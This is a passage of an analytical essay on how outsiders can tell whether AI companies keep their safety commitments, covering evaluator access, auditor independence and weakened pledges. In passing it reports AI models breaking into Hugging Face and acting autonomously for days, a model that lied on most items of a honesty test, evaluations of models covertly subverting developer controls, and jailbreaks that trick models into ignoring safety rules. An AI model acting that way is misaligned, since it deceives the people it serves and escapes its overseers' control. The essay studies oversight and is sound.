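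The dispute alone is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments, because the dismissals could be a careful company's response to mishandled secrets or a careless company's response to people who cause trouble. The loss of capacity is easier to establish. At least two of the three were doing work directly connected to what OpenAI had promised, and someone else now has to do it, whatever the reason for the dismissals. If OpenAI names successors and publishes further results on monitoring, the damage to that commitment was probably small.

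The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, fewer complaints from inside the company would not be evidence that its conduct had improved.

### What a departure shows

Most departures come with less explanation than these. A safety researcher may leave because the company ignored her results, a competitor doubled her pay, she wants to start a company, or her project is finished. She may not be free to say which. Low turnover is also ambiguous, since team members may be satisfied with how the company treats their work or may be waiting for valuable shares.

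A count of departures is weak evidence of whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. Suppose that 15% of safety staff leave each year at companies that keep their commitments and 25% at companies that don't. A team of 20 would then lose an average of three people a year at the first kind of company and five at the second. Five departures in a year are about twice as likely at the second kind, so seeing five would lower an observer's estimate that the company is keeping its commitments from 50% to about 34%. These turnover rates are invented, and nobody has measured whether the real ones differ.

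Departures that happen together also may not be independent evidence. Three researchers who resign in the same week may each have a separate grievance, or one of them may have founded a start-up and hired the other two.

A departure is more informative when a researcher gives up shares in order to criticise her employer, because the financial loss suggests she is sincere. She can still be mistaken, particularly about parts of the company she never saw. Specific claims also deserve more weight than general ones. Other employees, a regulator or a court can check a claim such as "They released the model before we finished the biological tests", whereas "safety is no longer a priority" could describe a broken promise or a lost argument about budgets.

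When the person responsible for a safety commitment leaves, the company's handling of the vacancy is often better evidence than the departure. If the company quickly appoints someone with similar skills, powers and staff, the commitment may hardly suffer. If it leaves the post empty for a year, gives the duties to a product manager or dissolves the team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in 2024, it has reduced its capacity to keep the commitment, regardless of why the person left. An observer can check for such changes by saving the list of safety staff named in each model report and comparing it with the next one.

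## Contracts and access for outside evaluators

Employees usually know whether their company ran its safety tests, but speaking out could put their jobs and shares at risk. Outside evaluators are freer to speak, provided the company lets them in and lets them publish. A company that had skipped its tests would have good reason not to allow both, so doing so is a promising signal for distinguishing companies that ran their tests from those that didn't.

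The signal's value depends on the contract. The company in the earlier example saves $12 million by skipping its tests and would lose $30 million if the public found out. An evaluator can expose the company only if the contract covers the skipped tests, the evaluator notices that they are missing, and the public hears about it. If each step has a 90% chance, the expected penalty is about $22 million, and the company is better off running the tests. Because the chances multiply, one bad clause can ruin an otherwise generous contract. If the company can block publication, and the chance that the public hears falls to 10%, the expected penalty drops to $2.4 million, well below the $12 million the company saves.

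### Terms that give access its value

A company can easily pass brief testing just before a launch. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for an assessment it summarised in September 2026. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary. METR disclosed these conditions and called the assessment preliminary.

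Giving evaluators more days wouldn't solve the whole problem. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this argument, but the break-in did happen during testing.

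The right to publish matters even when the company doesn't interfere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's own account of the dangers of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it and, to its credit, did neither. But a veto still makes favourable reviews less reassuring, because readers don't know whether the company blocked critical ones. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six of them favourable, and companies block three of the four critical ones. Six of the seven published reviews (86%) are then favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews written.

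A contract can allow redactions without giving the company a veto. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An honest company gives up little by granting them, and they let readers know that evidence is missing even if they can't learn what it is.

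The agreement is stricter about conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or exaggeration. But if an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test, and Apollo couldn't establish this independently, it would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish what she said. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, which is better than silence but would damage OpenAI much less than the engineer's claim.

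Money is less of a problem here than in ordinary auditing, because several evaluators refuse fees from the companies they examine. METR doesn't need such fees, having raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. The company's power to end the arrangement is a bigger worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Banks can't dismiss their supervisors, and an AI company could narrow this difference by promising a notice period and a public explanation if it ended access early.

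### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. It announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Boero writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

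OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

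| Arrangement | People and time | What evaluators can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days with the model | The model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Anthropic could edit the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review | A lightweight review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
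| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools and information | No veto, some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, researchers | Redactions, and confirmation of staff statements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and past results | Redactions, and nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

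In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they don't meet that pledge. The best evidence for his view comes from Transluce, one of the evaluators, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce had an incentive to present its new arrangement favourably, so the admission is credible.

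Transluce and OpenAI still intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. In the meantime, Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A list of refusals would be an unusually useful indicator because it would show what access a company is unwilling to give. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least the directors won't be able to claim they didn't know about them.

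Evaluating several companies together makes it harder for any one of them to arrange an examination that suits it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. If one company had refused something the other three allowed, readers could have asked why.

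Government institutes have taxpayer funding and can use classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, that a private evaluator shouldn't have. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. That access was voluntary, as it is for the British institute, whereas the European Commission can now legally require access. Voluntary access reveals more about a company's intentions, but a legal requirement still applies if the company changes its mind.

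Governments also have their own reasons to withhold findings. The administration halted the American centre's published assessments, so even if a company gave the centre full access, the public would still learn nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the British institute tests, have also promised resources to Britain's new biosecurity lab. There is no evidence that this has made any test more lenient, but an auditor with such a link to its client would have to disclose it.

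### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's reports of 5 November 2026 are the best recent test of what outside access can reveal. Between August and October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

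METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3.

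METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

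The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the public sentence may have been literally true, but it still made the acceleration sound smaller and more certain than Anthropic believed it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of the trackers described earlier could have discovered this, because they had only the public text.

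Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, which is fairly good evidence that the arrangement works. The publication of the headline figure is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had some reason to want it published. A company that improves its models twice as fast as before may worry regulators, but it may also attract investors.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore know that they are trusting METR's judgement on the central question, and METR acknowledged that they must do so far more than is ideal.

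Honest and dishonest companies both have secrets that competitors would like, so the redactions alone are weak evidence about Anthropic's sincerity. Its willingness to show the evidence to someone who isn't a competitor is a better test. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Fear of helping competitors is a weaker reason for refusing a confidential copy, although Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a parliamentary committee can keep a secret.

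An evaluator can also judge a company's redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. If METR did the same whenever a company withheld important evidence, readers would at least have a second opinion on whether the secrecy was necessary.

The most persuasive sign is a change that results from an evaluator's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published separate reviews of the original and the anticipated changes. Anyone can compare the versions of the report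 to see what changed because of the criticism.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" can mean that evaluators had ten days with a model or months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions about a single system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety.

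AAL-1 corresponds to best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI. AAL-2, which they consider a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

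By these descriptions, METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 would be AAL-1 at most, while its access to Anthropic's staff and internal data looks like a step towards AAL-2. No existing arrangement could rule out determined deception. In its study of AI research, METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had to rely on the company's records and staff to learn what those models could do.

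The proposal also includes an expiry condition, which is at least as useful as the levels. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or its safeguards, so auditors should state the assumptions behind a conclusion and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. A six-month-old assessment is weak evidence about a model that the company has since retrained.

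In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather the evidence were public, so that many researchers could debate it. Brundage and colleagues argue that many important details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from greater demand for audits.

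Cotra's objection applies most strongly to claims such as "this model is safe" and much less to claims such as "we ran these tests before release", which an auditor can check against records. Even an immature auditing profession could therefore be very useful to an observer who wants to know whether a company is carrying out a specific commitment.

### Auditors chosen by their clients

The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Having an auditor will then be as uninformative as having a safety framework is under California's law, and how each company chose its auditor will matter a great deal.

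A company can get a lenient audit from honest evaluators if it can learn their likely judgments before choosing one. Suppose each of five honest evaluators has an independent 70% chance of judging the company's tests inadequate. The company then has an 83% chance of finding at least one that approves.

The best evidence on how to keep evaluators independent of the companies they evaluate comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to commission yearly audits from private firms, which they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A technical team re-measured the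 pollution at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same firms behaved differently under the two systems, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The plants with more honest auditors also cut their pollution.

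The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the re-measurements or the pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides some evidence on separate factors from nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, and fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before. These are correlations, and factories may improve between visits, but the findings are a reason to rotate evaluators who work inside an AI company for months.

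AI companies choose their own evaluators, as audited firms did under the old Gujarat system. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, and says it does so to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An evaluator that takes no fee has less reason to please its client than a Gujarati audit firm had, but it can still lose access, and its staff can sometimes lose friends. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks this would disqualify METR under the rules for accountants.

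Random assignment would be difficult while only a few organisations can do the work. It is more practical to have a second team check the evaluator's work. That team could repeat a sample of the tests, or read the same internal documents and write its own conclusions before seeing the original report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the American regulator that inspects the auditors of public companies. Congress created that regulator in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it.

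So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. Its unfavourable review of Anthropic's evidence came out in May, and by October the company had given METR far better terms. This is only one case, and Anthropic was publicly calling for more outside scrutiny at the time. The November reports were more awkward for the company, so the terms it offers METR for the next assessment will be a harder test.

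## Company commitments that stalled or were weakened

Companies seldom announce that they aren't carrying out a safety commitment. Some change the promise in public (an *open revision*). Some keep the text but interpret it in a way that requires less of them (a *reinterpretation*). Others deliver late (a *missed date*) or stop mentioning the promise (a *silent disappearance*). Any list of known failures probably includes too few silent disappearances, because outsiders learn of an open revision the day it happens but have no event to alert them to a disappearance.

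### How often targets vanish

Too few AI commitments have reached their deadlines to show how often companies meet them, miss them or don't report the result, but climate targets offer a large sample. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had set a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and reported it to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses. 633 companies (61%) met their target, 88 (8.5%) failed, and 320 (31%) had disclosed no result by 2021. When 2020 came, for example, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its old target and contained new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

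Some companies replace a target with a tougher one, so not every vanished target was missed. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for vanished targets that promised to cut a company's total emissions by a set amount, and 63% of those would have failed. If that share held for all 320 vanished targets, companies missed about 290 targets in total and disclosed only 88 of those failures. Counting only disclosed results gives a success rate of 88%, when it was probably closer to 72%.

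Falling behind schedule gave some early warning, since companies whose targets disappeared were more likely to have been behind in earlier years than companies that met theirs. How ambitious a target was did not help predict failure.

The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted failing in their own sustainability reports. In general, Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to a failure from investors or environmental rating agencies, although ratings had improved when companies announced the targets. But after news stories about the failures of Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the two companies' shares did 4% to 6% worse than expected over about twelve trading days. These are only two cases, but they suggest that companies that admit a failure may do worse than those that keep quiet about it.

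The 31% figure isn't a base rate for AI. Emissions targets have a number and a year, and these companies reported to CDP, so researchers could find the gaps. Most AI safety promises have neither a number nor a regular report, which makes them easier to drop quietly. But there are few leading AI companies, and they get far more scrutiny than the average company with an emissions target.

### OpenAI's 20%

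In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute means access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

The 20% figure was imprecise. If OpenAI had, for example, 100 units of computing capacity that July, it could have kept its promise by providing either 20 units in each of the four years or 20 units in total, at 5 a year. If its capacity then tripled every year (an invented rate), it would have 2,700 units in the fourth year, and the safety work would receive 0.7% of that under the first reading and 0.2% under the second. The promise also covered work on the problem by any team, so OpenAI could have counted research done elsewhere in the company.

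In the first months of OpenAI's commitment, outsiders could see that the team had two prominent leaders, company co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, and that it published a research paper in December, but they could see nothing about its compute. The public warning sign came in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his board seat after Altman returned. According to sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever played no part in directing the team after that, and nobody else on it had the influence to win an argument about chips. One source said the chip shortage had begun well before these events.

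Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 people. Within days, Kahn reported, citing about six people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, but it is unclear from this summary whether that means 1–2% of the 2023 compute or of a much larger later total.

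OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". In the passages Kahn quotes, they stressed rigorous testing and didn't mention the 20% commitment. The commitment seems to have silently disappeared, though OpenAI could technically argue that the four-year period runs until July 2027.

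An outsider could therefore have known by May 2024, ten months after the promise. It would have been hard to know much sooner, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. While such a clause is in force, an observer can infer very little from a lack of complaints by former employees.

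A careful reader could still have been suspicious on the first day, because the announcement gave no yearly amount, no date for a progress report and no definition of what would count. It named the people who would do the research, but other executives controlled the chips.

### xAI's late framework

Missed deadlines are much easier to spot. Under the Seoul pledge, xAI had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft consisting largely of placeholders, and it did not publish a fuller version until August. This account comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which campaigns on such lapses and is hardly neutral. But anyone who read the draft in February could have seen that it did not fulfill the pledge.

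The new framework would be mildly encouraging on its own, since six months is not a long delay for a first attempt at a difficult document. It barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, but a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a coding model that works on its own may be more dangerous, and gives no explanation from xAI for the six-month delay.

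xAI missed its deadline and reinterpreted its commitment within a week. A tracker that only checked whether the document existed would have recorded an improvement in August, just as the evidence about xAI's conduct got worse.

A safety document can also be missing for only a few days. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". Its spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is plausible but unproven,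 and the question had little practical importance by then, a problem with any safety document that arrives after launch.

### A new reading on release day

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex depends on two columns of a table in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists dangerous capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards OpenAI will require. Once a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developers' intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. It sets no further condition. The risk column, however, describes a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

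On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and said that tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the text wasn't ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither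 confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a safeguard is only needed where the risk exists and the framework describes this risk as a combination of two abilities. But the company treated missing evidence about the two abilities differently. It had no definite proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it acknowledged having no robust test, relied on substitutes, and took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. The reading mattered because OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes.

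An outsider could have found all this on release day by comparing two public documents. There was a warning sign ten months earlier, when the framework listed long-range autonomy among the abilities that needed more research before anyone could measure them rigorously. This mattered because a company is free to decide whether a condition applies when nobody can measure it.

The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, head of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. Several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific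 questions about this but promised a thorough review and a technical report. Even Johnston conceded that the definition of "Critical" left room for dispute. It requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

### Promises to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that view. But anyone with the old versions can check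 whether a company changed its text.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 24 February 2026.

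Anthropic argued publicly that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

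Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for changing it. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But any company would face the same pressure if it promised an expensive pause and decided for itself whether a model had crossed the threshold. Such a company can leave its promise unchanged for years and never keep it, because it never finds a model dangerous enough to require a pause. An unchanged promise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the company is carrying out its commitment.

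The best argument for revising a commitment openly is that customers and governments at least know they can no longer count on a pause. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. In exchange for dropping the pause, Anthropic's new policy has sections on risk reports and external review. METR later published useful, critical reviews of the company's risk reports, though such reviews don't stop a launch.

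The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. A more specific sign appeared shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, when Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law instead of submitting its existing policy. Submitting the existing policy would have made the pause promise legally binding. According to Gallagher, the separate document defined levels of risk but attached no binding protections to them. About two months later, Anthropic dropped the pause promise. The separate document showed that Anthropic wanted to keep the option of dropping the promise, but it didn't prove that the company planned to, because lawyers often advise against making a voluntary promise enforceable.

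OpenAI loosened its own limits in April 2025. It had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the update as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them, which is compatible with Fortune's account. The Axios article contains no reply from Google DeepMind or Meta. The only company it quotes in response is Mistral, which complained that the index penalises openly available models.

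### A pause that happened

OpenAI's 2025 framework kept the promise to halt development at the Critical level, and in August 2026 the company had to decide what that promise required. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

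Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and new monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards.

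OpenAI seems to have largely kept this costly promise, though eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* described the pause as "narrower than the word implies". Smaller training runs continued, including some work on Astra. Under the framework, OpenAI would halt development only until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, which a company can do quickly. OpenAI went considerably further by keeping the large run on hold until the new requirements were in place.

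It is harder to know how much the promise influenced the two-week pause, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, an embarrassment that might have led any company to stop and repair its systems. Altman credited the promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders also have only OpenAI's word for what it paused. Still, the company named specific training runs, gave dates, and announced an unwelcome test result almost four weeks before the release. By 18 August, an observer had good reason to believe that OpenAI was giving something up to keep its promise.

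### Signs that recur

| Promise | Date | Who could measure it | Change to the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute | End of a four-year period | Nobody, without an agreed definition | None known | Silent disappearance |
| xAI: publish a framework | February 2025 | Anyone | Placeholders replaced six months late | Missed date |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards at High | None | OpenAI, without a robust test | New reading on release day | Reinterpretation |
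| Anthropic: pause without adequate protections | None | Anthropic | Promise dropped in a new version | Open revision |
| OpenAI: halt at Critical | None | OpenAI | Rewrite announced during the pause | Largely kept |

The most common weakness is the lack of an agreed measure. It also affected the White House commitments, under which companies promised to reward outsiders who found flaws. In 2024, the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important problems, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the commitment's wording was so vague that these programmes arguably complied anyway.

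The commitments also lacked interim dates. A promise to pause can't have a calendar date, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous, but a company can commit to testing for the danger every few months and publishing the results. The emissions study suggests this would help, because falling behind schedule was a warning sign there, and observers can't see a company fall behind if it has no schedule.

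A less obvious pattern is that no one responsible for a commitment has the power to carry it out. Two famous researchers were attached to the compute promise, but they didn't control the chips. OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group a formal role, but the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. A useful indicator is therefore whether the named person or group controls whatever the promise requires.

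Changes to a framework's text are the easiest sign to monitor and to overinterpret. Anthropic's policy went through at least five versions between September 2023 and February 2026, about one every seven months, and many changes are harmless. Timing can also mislead, because if a company releases an important model every 60 days, a change made on a random day has a 50% chance of falling within the 30 days before a release. A change is much more suspicious if it affects the rule that the new model would otherwise trigger, as OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex did. California's disclosure rule should give observers more such changes to compare. However, a company may reinterpret a rule without changing the text, and then the only trace may be a note deep inside a model's safety report.

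These few chosen cases don't establish that the signs predict anything. People know about them mostly because something went wrong and a journalist or campaigner noticed. The one promise OpenAI largely kept had nearly the same warning signs as the others: no date, a threshold the company judged for itself, and a framework under revision. Even if every failure showed a given sign, a single kept promise that also showed it would be consistent with the sign appearing in anywhere from 3% to 100% of kept promises. The likelihood ratio could therefore be anywhere from 1 to very high.

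## Choosing, combining and testing a set of indicators

With so few past cases, nobody can look up which signs best predict that an AI company will keep a safety commitment. But an observer can choose indicators for a new commitment before the outcome is known, and check later whether they worked. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define what "carried out" means and when to judge it.
2. List the signals that could appear at each point between the promise and the result.
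3. Drop the signals that outsiders can't see, that come too late or that are easy to fake.
4. Write down what would count as strong, weak or no evidence, with dates.
5. Combine the signals into one probability without counting the same evidence twice.
6. Score the forecast once the result is in.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good test case because its first deadlines were still several weeks away in early December 2026.

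### What the companies agreed to

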